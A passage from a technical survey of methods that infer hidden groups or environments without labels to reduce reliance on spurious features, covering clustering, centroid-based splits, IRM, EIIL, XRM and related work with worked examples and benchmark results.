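where $P_a$ is the distribution of group $a$'s features and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one region. The ordinary network of Seo and colleagues recognised 41.0% of the blond men. Its average over the four groups was 80.4%, so it must have recognised at least 80.7% of the blond women. The region where the network answers "blond" therefore holds at least 80.7% of the women's features but only 41.0% of the men's.

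This shows that the groups differ, but a clustering algorithm may still miss the difference because it isn't given each group's accuracy and divides the data along whatever varies most.

### GEORGE

Sohoni et al. turned the observation into a method called GEORGE:

1. Train a model with ERM and extract its features for every training example.
2. Reduce the features to a few dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
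3. Cluster the examples of each class separately.
4. Train a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

Step 3 clusters each class separately because a trained network's features differ mainly by class. Clustering all the examples at once would largely reproduce the class labels.

GEORGE chooses the number of clusters automatically. It then over-clusters, dividing the data into more clusters than that number, so that a small group isn't merged into a large one.

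On CelebA, the cluster that best matched the blond men contained 88% of them. They made up only 14% of the cluster, about two and a half times their share of all blond people. Group DRO can reduce the average loss of such a cluster mostly by improving on the women, and worst-group accuracy was only 53.7%. It rose to 87.3% when Sohoni et al. instead clustered features from BiT, a large pretrained image network. The low accuracy was evidently due to the ERM model's features, which did not separate the men well enough, rather than to group DRO itself.

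*No Subclass Left Behind* claims improvements in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training of up to 15 points in its original 2020 abstract and up to 22 points in its 2022 revision.

### Weighting clusters by size and loss

Seo and colleagues keep the clusters but replace group DRO with a weight for each cluster. They train a base network in the ordinary way for 100 epochs, then cluster its features within each class using k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. They use $K = 8$ in all their experiments. They then keep the clusters fixed and train a new network, the main model, from scratch.

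The weight of cluster $k$ is its average loss under the main model divided by its size:

$$\omega_k = \frac{L_k}{N_k}, \qquad L_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i \in k} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

At every training step, the algorithm updates the weights with a moving average, draws a batch, rescales the weights in the batch to sum to one, and takes a gradient step:

$$\omega_k \leftarrow (1-m)\,\omega_k + m\,\frac{L_k}{N_k}, \qquad \bar\alpha_i = \frac{\omega_{k(i)}}{\sum_j \omega_{k(j)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i \bar\alpha_i \nabla \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

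Here $k(i)$ is the cluster of example $i$, $\eta$ is the step size and $m = 0.3$. The moving average keeps a brief jump in the loss from changing the weights too abruptly.

Since every one of a cluster's $N_k$ examples has weight $L_k/N_k$, the cluster's total weight is just $L_k$. Its size cancels out. Suppose 1,000 bird pictures fall into four clusters that match the four groups exactly:

| Cluster | Images | Average loss | Weight per image | Share of total weight |
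|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 700 | 0.05 | 0.00007 | 2% |
| waterbirds on water | 250 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 4% |
| landbirds on water | 40 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 27% |
| waterbirds on land | 10 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 67% |

This weighting gives the ten waterbirds on land 67% of the total weight, compared with 1% in ordinary training. As the main model learns to classify them, their loss falls and so does their share. If all four clusters had the same loss, each would get 25%.

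Now suppose the clustering instead puts 200 waterbirds on water in one cluster and mixes the remaining 50 with the ten on land in the other. The mixed cluster has an average loss of (50 × 0.10 + 10 × 1.50) / 60 = 0.33, so each image in it has a weight of 0.0056. The ten waterbirds on land now have only 5% of the total weight, while the 50 waterbirds on water in the same cluster have 26%. Together, all the waterbirds on water still have about seven times the weight of those on land.

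### Results on CelebA and the role of class balance

Seo and colleagues tested the method on 26 CelebA attributes for which ordinary training showed a bias linked to gender. They used ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50. The table gives their 2021 results in percent. "Average" means the unweighted average over the four groups.

| Method | Blond hair, average | Blond hair, worst group | 26 tasks, average | 26 tasks, worst group |
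|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.4 | 41.0 | 71.6 | 36.8 |
| Learning from Failure, last layer only | 84.9 | 58.0 | 73.7 | 44.7 |
| GEORGE | 83.1 | 65.5 | 76.7 | 50.4 |
| Class weighting | 83.4 | 53.6 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| Seo and colleagues | 90.2 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 87.9 | 80.5 | 68.0 |

The method nearly matched group DRO across the 26 tasks without using gender labels. It was less successful on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 62.4% for ERM, 71.4% for the clustering method and 80.8% for group DRO.

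The comparison with Learning from Failure is weaker than it looks because Seo and colleagues used the method only to fine-tune the last layer of an ordinary network, after the published code gave results below ERM on CelebA. Liu and colleagues had measured 77.2% worst-group accuracy for the full method in classifying hair colour, using a larger network.

Class weighting, the more revealing baseline, gives rare classes more weight without trying to find groups, yet it beat both Learning from Failure and GEORGE over the 26 tasks. By Seo and colleagues' figures, class weighting alone accounts for about two thirds of their method's gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM. For hair colour the share is only 30%, so the clusters contribute much more there. Just Train Twice also owed part of its success to balancing the labels.

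In the ablation on hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 57.4% with weights based only on loss, 76.6% with weights based only on size, and 82.5% with both. This agrees with the weights in the four-cluster example. Loss alone would give the waterbirds on land about 15% of the total weight, because the larger clusters would still count for more, while size alone would give them 25%.

The method also did no harm on six CelebA attributes with little gender bias, where average worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 81.0% under ERM to 84.1%.

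### When clusters miss the groups

Clustering can fail because the features don't separate the spurious attribute, as with GEORGE on CelebA. Rare groups are especially easy to miss. For example, ten images scattered around the edge of a large cluster don't form their own cluster, even if a classifier trained with group labels could distinguish them from the rest.

The clusters may also follow differences unrelated to the bias. For example, an algorithm could reasonably divide waterbirds by species. If 5% of each species' pictures show it on land, every cluster has the same share of land pictures, and reweighting the clusters leaves the bias unchanged. Sohoni et al. found that clusters could follow meaningful subclasses, which is useful to someone auditing a dataset but doesn't guarantee that the clusters expose the attribute the model relies on.

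The number of clusters, $K$, is also hard to choose. Too few clusters merge groups, while too many produce tiny clusters of unusual or mislabelled images, which group DRO may treat as the worst group. *No Subclass Left Behind* reports that a wrong number hurts the final model. Seo and colleagues found stable results for any $K$ of at least 4, but they checked this only on CelebA and measured the average over groups, which can hide changes in the worst group.

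### Distance to the class averages

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a number of clusters. Its method, NSF (Neutralizing Spurious Features), computes each class's centroid (the average of its features) and divides the class in two. Examples closer to another class's centroid than to their own class's form the presumed minority, and the rest form the majority.

The two-weight model used earlier for gradient starvation, in which a spurious feature of strength $B$ agrees with the label $y = \pm1$ with probability $p$, shows when this works. The centroids are at $y\,\big((2p-1)B,\; 1\big)$, with the spurious coordinate first. Subtracting an example's squared distance to the other centroid from its squared distance to its own gives

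$$d_{\text{aligned}} = -4\,\big[1 + (2p-1)B^2\big], \qquad d_{\text{conflicting}} = -4\,\big[1 - (2p-1)B^2\big]$$

An aligned example is always closer to its own centroid. A conflicting example is closer to the other one exactly when

$$(2p-1)\,B^2 > 1.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $B = 3$, the left side is 8.1 and the split is perfect. Lowering $B$ to 1 reduces the left side to 0.9, and the method finds no minority.

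Li and colleagues present their assumption as independent of the task and contrast it with the assumption that biases are simple. But this condition has the same form as the earlier condition for a network to learn the bias before the core feature. In this model, distances and training errors fail to reveal the same weak biases. This matches NSF's stated limitation that it may not apply when the bias is weak.

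For each class, NSF averages the two subsets' means with equal weight to estimate where the class's centroid would be without the bias. It learns a scaling factor and an offset for each feature, shared by all classes, to move examples towards these balanced centroids. In the two-weight model, the best solution sets the spurious feature to zero and leaves the core feature unchanged. Finally, NSF retrains the last layer on equal numbers of minority and majority examples.

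Everything after feature extraction takes seconds. On Waterbirds, replacing the two subsets with random examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.1% to 74.0%, so the split matters.

The next table compares worst-group accuracies in percent. CHORD is a successor to NSF. DFR (Deep Feature Reweighting) retrains only the last layer, using a validation set with group labels.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
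|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| NSF | none | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| CHORD | none | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| DFR | validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

NSF and group DRO both average 82.0% over the four datasets, but only because NSF makes up on CivilComments what it loses on the other three. NSF and CHORD also train on the validation examples, without using their group labels, whereas Just Train Twice uses those examples only to choose settings.

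On CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%.

### Several feature spaces

A bias that is hard to see in one network's features may be easy to see in another's, as GEORGE's gain from BiT features had suggested. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) based CHORD on this idea in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. For the photo datasets, CHORD uses the centroid rule to split every class separately in the features of six pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINO. It keeps only which side of each split an example falls on, so the feature spaces don't need to match.

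CHORD then tests each split in the features of the model it is debiasing. It learns a transformation that suppresses the difference between the two sides, then checks which outlying examples return to their own class's centroid. It treats these examples as evidence of a bias, combines the evidence from all the splits into sampling weights, and retrains the last layer. An example can receive weight from a single split, so the networks' splits don't have to agree.

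On CelebA, the extra networks raised worst-group accuracy from 84.3% to 89.1%. Replacing all six splits with random ones of the same sizes lowered it to 75.3%. But in another test, adding one random split to the model's own raised accuracy from 82.4% to between 83.2% and 83.8%, so a small part of the gain may not come from information from the other networks. The check also has a large effect. With a fully random split in place of CLIP's, accuracy was 83.4% with the check and 77.1% without it.

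CREMA-D, a speech dataset of actors expressing six emotions, gave a broader test because researchers could evaluate one model under five definitions of the groups, based on sex, race and age. The average worst-group accuracy was 59.6% for ERM, 60.6% for NSF and 67.0% for CHORD.

CHORD considers only examples that are outliers in the original model's features. The other networks can help sort these examples, but they can't add a bias-conflicting example that the original features place near its own class. CHORD also never retrains the original features, so they must already contain enough information about the core feature.

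### Concept tokens from a diffusion model

In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) look for an attribute instead of a cluster. Their method, D2CP, trains a diffusion model that reconstructs each image from a small set of concept tokens. Ideally, each token represents one visual property, such as gender.

A linear classifier then learns to predict the label from the tokens. D2CP takes the images that this classifier gets right most confidently and averages each token over them, separately for each class. With $\bar E_{c,k}$ for the average of token $k$ in class $c$, and $\Delta W_k$ for the difference between the classifier's weights on that token for the two classes, the token's score is

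$$r_{c,k} = \big|\langle \bar E_{c,k},\, \Delta W_k \rangle\big|$$

D2CP selects tokens that score highly for both classes and converts them into a yes-or-no pseudo-attribute for every image. Group DRO then trains the main model on the resulting four groups.

On CelebA, replacing the selected token with one from another face changed the apparent gender and left most other details unchanged. The pseudo-attribute matched the true gender for 80% to 99% of the training images in three groups, but for only 50.3% in the rarest group, where reliability mattered most.

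Training with random, mined and true attributes shows how much this costs. These are worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Random | Mined | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3 | 83.3 | 90.4 |
| CelebA | 68.5 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| Two-colour Colored MNIST | 0.0 | 88.4 | 92.8 |

The headline results are higher, at 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, because the full method adds pseudo-labels from a separate technique called XRM. Selecting the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data also required group labels for that data.

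The score measures how much a token helps predict the label, so a core feature can also score highly. D2CP assumes that the classifier relies more on the bias than on the core feature. If the classifier relied more on the bird than on the background, D2CP could select the bird as the spurious attribute.

### Readable rules

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) replaces cluster numbers with human-readable rules that a computer can run on text, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". Unlike a cluster number, such a rule describes what the examples have in common.

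In UNMASK, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a true-or-false expression. UNMASK keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then tests whether the classifier uses each pattern by having a language model edit a sentence to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The pattern passes if the classifier's probability for the associated label drops. Each remaining pattern, combined with the label, defines groups for debiasing.

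This last test separates bias in the data from bias in the model. On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten rules, while RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, relied on six. Neither model used the rule that combined words such as "always" in the premise with "never" in the hypothesis, although matching that rule multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten.

The test also rejected every rule examined on two film-review datasets. The rules described sentiment words, which correlate with the label because they express what the task is about. Clustering has no comparable check, so it can treat a core feature as spurious.

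On CivilComments, UNMASK's rules recovered all of the eight demographic identities labelled by annotators except "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the rules raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for groups labelled by hand. Rules based on single words that correlate with a label reached 68.2% after the same statistical filtering. When the debiasing method was a product of experts instead, the single words did better, reaching 69.3% without the filtering, compared with 66.0% for UNMASK's rules.

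UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a short expression can describe. Ravuru and Srivastava name topic and writing style among those it misses. Their edits may also change more than the targeted pattern and often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one rule contributes.

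## Environment inference and invariant learning

Environment inference also divides the training data without group labels, but it uses a stricter criterion than clustering. It splits the data into environments in which some feature predicts the label differently, so that a new model can learn to ignore that feature. This last step, called invariant learning, is older and originally relied on environments supplied by people.

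### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant learning seeks features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Suppose waterbirds nearly always appear on water in pictures from one region but only slightly more often than landbirds do in pictures from another. A lake in the background is then strong evidence in the first region and weak evidence in the second, while webbed feet are good evidence in both. With $\Phi(x)$ for the features that a model extracts from an input, the condition is

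$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2]$$

for every feature value $h$ and every pair of environments. A model that extracts the same features from every picture also meets this condition, so the objective must reward accuracy too. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) does both by choosing $\Phi$ together with a classifier $w$ that uses its output:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

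$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The constraint requires a single classifier $w$ to be the best in every environment. If $\Phi$ includes the background, the best classifier for the first region gives the background more weight than the best classifier for the second does, so no single $w$ is best for both.

Checking the constraint means solving a separate optimisation problem for every candidate $\Phi$, which *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls generally infeasible. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty:

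$$\sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient shows whether the loss in environment $e$ would fall if all the model's scores were scaled up or down. In two-colour Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other. A colour-only model gives a probability of 85%, or a score of 1.73, to the label that the colour indicates. The derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the first environment and +0.087 in the second. A digit-only model gives a probability of 75% to the label that the digit indicates, which is the correct probability in both environments, so its penalty is zero. But the colour-only model has a lower average loss, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 19 for the digit-only model to have the lower objective.

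*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) summarises the main criticism of invariant risk minimization (IRM), from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). On some non-linear datasets, the IRMv1 penalty has several optima, not all of which are invariant predictors. IRM's original guarantee covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse environments, while most benchmarks are non-linear and have few environments.

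The penalty can also be low for reasons unrelated to invariance. An example with margin $m$ contributes $-m\,\sigma(-m)$ to the derivative, which is only −0.0005 at a margin of 10. A large network that has confidently memorised its training data therefore incurs almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. Creager and colleagues also cite an image classification comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ERM when all methods were given equal tuning.

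### Inferring environments from a reference model

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Assign the training examples to two environments so that the IRMv1 penalty on the reference model is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on these environments, using IRM or group DRO.

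To make step 2 solvable by gradient ascent, Creager and colleagues give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. The soft loss of an environment and the search over assignments are

$$\tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\, \ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_{e} \big\| \nabla_{w}\, \tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi,\, q)\big|_{w=1} \big\|$$

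With two environments, the algorithm searches for one probability per training example. It then uses these probabilities to assign each example to an environment at random.

For a two-class model, an example with margin $m$ contributes $-m\,\sigma(-m)$, which is negative when the reference model is right and positive when it is wrong. Contributions of opposite sign cancel within an environment, so the best assignment, which maximizes the total, puts all the correct predictions in one environment and all the errors in the other. The first run of Just Train Twice divides the data in the same way, and EIIL's search likewise has no basis for dividing the data if the reference model makes no errors.

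Two-colour Colored MNIST shows why this division can be useful. Creager and colleagues pooled the 50,000 training images and discarded the original environments. A reference model that uses only colour is correct exactly when colour and label agree, so the search separates those images from the rest.

| Environment | Images | Colour agrees with label | Digit agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first | 25,000 | 90% | 75% |
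| Original, second | 25,000 | 80% | 75% |
| Inferred, first | 42,500 | 100% | 75% |
| Inferred, second | 7,500 | 0% | 75% |

Red might correspond to label 1 in the first inferred environment and label 0 in the second. The digit agrees with the label equally often in both because the dataset's creators flipped labels and colours independently. Creager and colleagues measure the difference between environments by how much the average label for a given colour changes. It changes by 0.1 between the original environments and by 1, the maximum, between the inferred ones. In the inferred environments, the derivatives for the colour-only model are −0.26 and +1.47, which makes its IRMv1 penalty about 150 times as large as in the original ones.

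Dividing the images into two environments helps even without the penalty. IRM weights both environments equally, so the 7,500 images whose colour disagrees with the label have the same total weight as the 42,500 whose colour agrees. After this reweighting, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, so it no longer predicts the label.

### Results on four datasets

The table gives the 2021 results in percent, using worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CivilComments and ordinary test accuracy for the other two datasets. The last column gives results for IRM with the original environments on Colored MNIST and for group DRO with real group labels on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

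| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | With supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| Adult-Confounded | 31.1 | 78.8 | – |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

On Colored MNIST, the inferred environments worked slightly better than the original ones, as the stronger penalty would suggest. A network trained on grey images reached 72.6%. With its default setting, Learning from Failure scored 90.0% on the test images but only 15.0% on its training data. It had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour indicated, which is right for 90% of the test images.

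Adult-Confounded uses American census records from 1994 to test whether a model can predict if a person earns more than $50,000. Creager and colleagues resampled the records so that 94% of men and 6% of women earned more than that in the training set, and reversed the percentages in the test set. In a separate run, the full method scored 79.8%, compared with 69.2% without the penalty and 17.6% for IRM with random environments. Most of the benefit in that run came from dividing the data into environments and weighting them equally. These scores are optimistic because each method's settings were chosen using up to 20 evaluations on the test set.

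The CivilComments result shows little about environment inference. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set, and the model they chose predicted the same class for every comment. It therefore misclassified every comment in the other class and no others, so the inferred environments were the class labels.

### When the reference model relies less on the bias

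A reference model that has learned the core feature produces the wrong environments. Suppose it uses only the digit in Colored MNIST. Its errors are the images with flipped labels, so the digit agrees with the label in all of one environment and none of the other, while colour agrees with the label in 85% of both. Colour is now the invariant feature, and a model trained on these environments should learn to use it and ignore the digit.

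Creager and colleagues made EIIL fail by changing the share of flipped labels. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM learned the digit and did well, while EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when given a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, which confirms that the original reference model caused the failure.

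The reference model doesn't have to depend entirely on the bias. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues used a network trained for one epoch as the reference, and most of the bias-conflicting images still ended up in the same inferred environment. Training the reference longer gave worse results.

Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training the reference model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, repeated the Waterbirds experiment with reference models trained for different numbers of steps. EIIL's validation accuracy was 95.8% with a 500-step reference and 94.7% with a 100-step one, but it did much better on the test groups with the 100-step reference.

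*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) compiled results in which EIIL's worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA when the validation set used for tuning had no group labels. Both lower scores are below ERM's in the same comparison.

### Training the environments and the model together

The method of Huang and colleagues, EDNIL, replaces the frozen reference model with a network that has one output head per environment. The heads share an encoder, and each head learns its own relation between the spurious attribute and the label. An example probably belongs to the environment whose head predicts its label best:

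$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp(-\ell_e / \tau)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(-\ell_{e'} / \tau)}$$

Here $\ell_e$ is the loss of head $e$ on the example, and $\tau$ controls how sharp the assignment is. If one head has learned that red means "1" and another that red means "0", a red image labelled "1" might have a loss of 0.1 under the first head and 2.3 under the second. With $\tau = 1$, the image belongs to the first environment with 90% probability.

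The network's training loss has three parts. The first makes the heads differ by strengthening each example's most probable assignment, with extra weight for small environments. The second keeps environment and label independent, because otherwise the network could put each class in its own environment. The third penalises differences between environments in the average loss of the invariant model, which is trained at the same time using IRM, so that the division doesn't follow features that model has already learned.

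Huang and colleagues tested EDNIL on four datasets. The table gives percent accuracy on the hardest test set or group. For SNLI, this is the set of examples that a model receiving only the hypothesis gets confidently wrong. The last column gives results for IRM with environments built from knowledge of the bias.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM, ideal environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Confounded | 40.7 | 70.2 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
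| Colored MNIST, 20% label noise | 21.7 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Waterbirds | 72.8 | 68.6 | 78.6 | 83.2 |
| SNLI | 52.6 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 56.9 |

EDNIL nearly matched IRM trained with ideal environments on the two simpler datasets. On Adult-Confounded, removing the loss term that keeps environment and label independent lowered accuracy to 41.3%, about the same as ERM. On SNLI, IRM gained only 4.3 points over ERM even with ideal environments, so IRM itself was the limit and better environment inference could not have helped much.

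EDNIL needs no group labels for training or tuning, since Huang and colleagues chose its settings on a random tenth of the training data. For Waterbirds, though, they first merged the original training and validation sets. Each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the validation set, so merging raised the share of bias-conflicting images from 5% to about 14% and made the correlation between bird and background considerably weaker than in the usual benchmark.

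### Two models trained on separate halves

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, keeps memorisation from hiding the bias-conflicting examples by judging each example with a model that has not trained on it. It has four steps:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one of two identical networks, the "twins", on each.
2. During training, replace an example's label with the prediction of the twin that doesn't train on it, with a probability that increases with that twin's confidence.
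3. Choose the settings that leave the most labels changed at the end.
4. Put an example in the minority environment if either twin misclassifies its original label, and in the majority environment otherwise.

With $p$ for the confidence of the twin that has not trained on the example and $n$ for the number of classes, the probability in step 2 is

$$\Big(p - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

For two classes, this probability is 0 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.2 at 0.6 and 0.8 at 0.9. Suppose the first twin's half includes a waterbird on land, and the second twin classifies it as a landbird with a confidence of 0.9. The first twin then trains on the label "landbird" with a probability of 0.8. This makes it rely more on the background, and its mistakes have the same effect on the second twin. On Waterbirds, the labels changed almost only in the two bias-conflicting groups.

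XRM also assigns environments to the validation examples, so tuning requires no group labels. The next table gives the worst-group accuracy (%) of group DRO with groups from three sources. The groups in the class-label column use no information about the bias.

| Dataset | Class labels | Human annotations | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
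| MNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |

XRM averaged 80.4% over the first four datasets, compared with 80.5% for human annotations. Group DRO probably failed with the human annotations on Colored MNIST because minimising the worst environment's loss still favours colour. Even in the worse of the two original environments, colour predicts the label correctly for 80% of the images, while the digit does so for only 75%.

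The inferred groups don't suit every training algorithm. When Pezeshki and colleagues cut all groups to the same size instead of using group DRO, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6% with XRM's groups and 65.4% with class labels alone.

XRM also assumes that the feature learned first is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with two versions of Colored MNIST in which colour was the core feature and the digit was the spurious one. ERM scored 75% and 85%, the highest accuracy possible from colour alone, while XRM with group DRO scored 40% and 57%. Pooled inputs and labels alone can't show whether the feature learned first is spurious.

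### Environments from distances to class averages

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, infer the environments from the network they are training, so there is no separate reference model. After a few epochs of ordinary training, they compute a prototype for each class, which is the average of its features scaled to unit length. An example's margin is its cosine similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other's:

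$$s(x, y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y})$$

Examples below the median margin form one environment, and the rest form the other. Training then continues with the IRMv1 penalty and a second penalty on the variance of the loss between environments. The margin resembles NSF's centroid distances, but the median split always puts half the examples in each environment, however rare the bias-conflicting ones are.

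Splitting the training set into equal halves limits how different the environments can be. Only 5% of the Waterbirds training images are bias-conflicting, so they can make up at most 10% of either half. Even with a perfect ranking, the background agrees with the label in 90% of one environment and 100% of the other, a much smaller contrast than EIIL is designed to produce. Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the low-margin environment is conflicting, but their plot uses test images, half of which are conflicting.

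ProME trains the features without group labels, but its second stage depends on them. The researchers save the network at several points, replace the last layer of each saved copy with one fitted on group-balanced validation data, and keep the version with the best worst-group validation accuracy. ProME's final scores were 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. DFR fits a new last layer to an ordinary network in the same way. In the published results they cite, it comes within a point of ProME on Waterbirds and CelebA but is 8.6 points lower on CivilComments.

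Most of the effect of the environments disappears in the second stage. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over three runs.

| First stage | Before the new last layer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Margin split, both penalties | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Margin split, no penalties | 73.0 | 90.7 |
| Split by loss, both penalties | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Margins from a frozen reference model | 69.0 | 90.6 |

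The penalties raised accuracy by about 6 points at first but made no clear difference to the final score, and splitting by loss did at least as well as splitting by margin. Differences also shrank on CivilComments, where the gap between the best and worst variants fell from 10.0 to 0.3 points. The data used to fit the last layer mattered far more. Over ten Waterbirds runs with the full method, accuracy was 92.5% with group-balanced validation data and 73.8% with group-balanced training data, which included only 56 waterbirds on land.

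## What inputs and labels alone cannot reveal

XRM failed when colour was the core feature, and a better way of inferring environments would not have fixed this. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that two processes can generate the same inputs and labels even when the core feature in one is the spurious feature in the other. An algorithm that receives only this data can't tell the two processes apart, so whatever it learns will be wrong for one of them.

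### Two worlds with the same data

The simplest example comes from Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* Each of two features suggests one of two labels, and among examples with the same label their errors are unrelated. In world A, feature 1 is the core feature and disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments. Feature 2 is spurious and disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. In world B the roles are swapped. With 1,000 examples per environment, the counts are:

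| Features that match the label | A, first | A, second | A, pooled | B, first | B, second | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 720 | 560 | 1,280 | 720 | 560 | 1,280 |
| only feature 1 | 80 | 240 | 320 | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| only feature 2 | 180 | 140 | 320 | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| neither | 20 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Anyone who knows the environments can see which feature keeps its 20% error rate. But the pooled columns are identical, and more pooled data would have the same proportions.

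Suppose the spurious feature disagrees with the label 90% of the time at test time. A model that uses feature 1 scores 80% in world A and 10% in world B. A model that chooses at random whenever the features disagree scores 45% in both worlds, which is worse than guessing on every input.

The two features don't have to be equally predictive. Lin and colleagues started from two-colour Colored MNIST, where the digit agrees with the label in 75% of the pooled images and the colour in 85%. The pooled rates are the same if colour is the core feature and agrees with the label in 85% of images in both environments, while the digit agrees in 80% of one environment and 70% of the other. They built this second dataset, called MCOLOR, and ran the same methods on both. The spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of the test images.

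| Method | Environments given | Colored MNIST, test accuracy (%) | MCOLOR, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL learned to use the digit on both datasets, which was right for Colored MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR. ERM and Learning from Failure relied mainly on colour in both cases. Only IRM, which received the true environments, did well on both.

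### The general theorem

The theorem assumes that the core features and some independent noise determine the label, and that the input mixes core and spurious features without losing information about either. It also requires the spurious features and the label to have a non-zero joint probability. For any such pooled data, there is another process that generates the same distribution but in which at least one of the original spurious features is core.

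The proof relies on the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in more than one order. With $v$ for the core feature and $s$ for the spurious one,

$$P(v, s, y) = P(s)\,P(y \mid s)\,P(v \mid y, s)$$

Read from left to right, this describes a process for generating Colored MNIST in which the label depends on colour. The process draws a colour, then a label with the probability it has for that colour, and then a digit that fits both. It produces the same pooled images as the original process. Unlike the numerical examples, this general proof doesn't construct separate environments.

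The theorem doesn't imply that both explanations are equally plausible. Someone who knows that the task is to read digits can reject the second one immediately, but this knowledge isn't in the inputs and labels.

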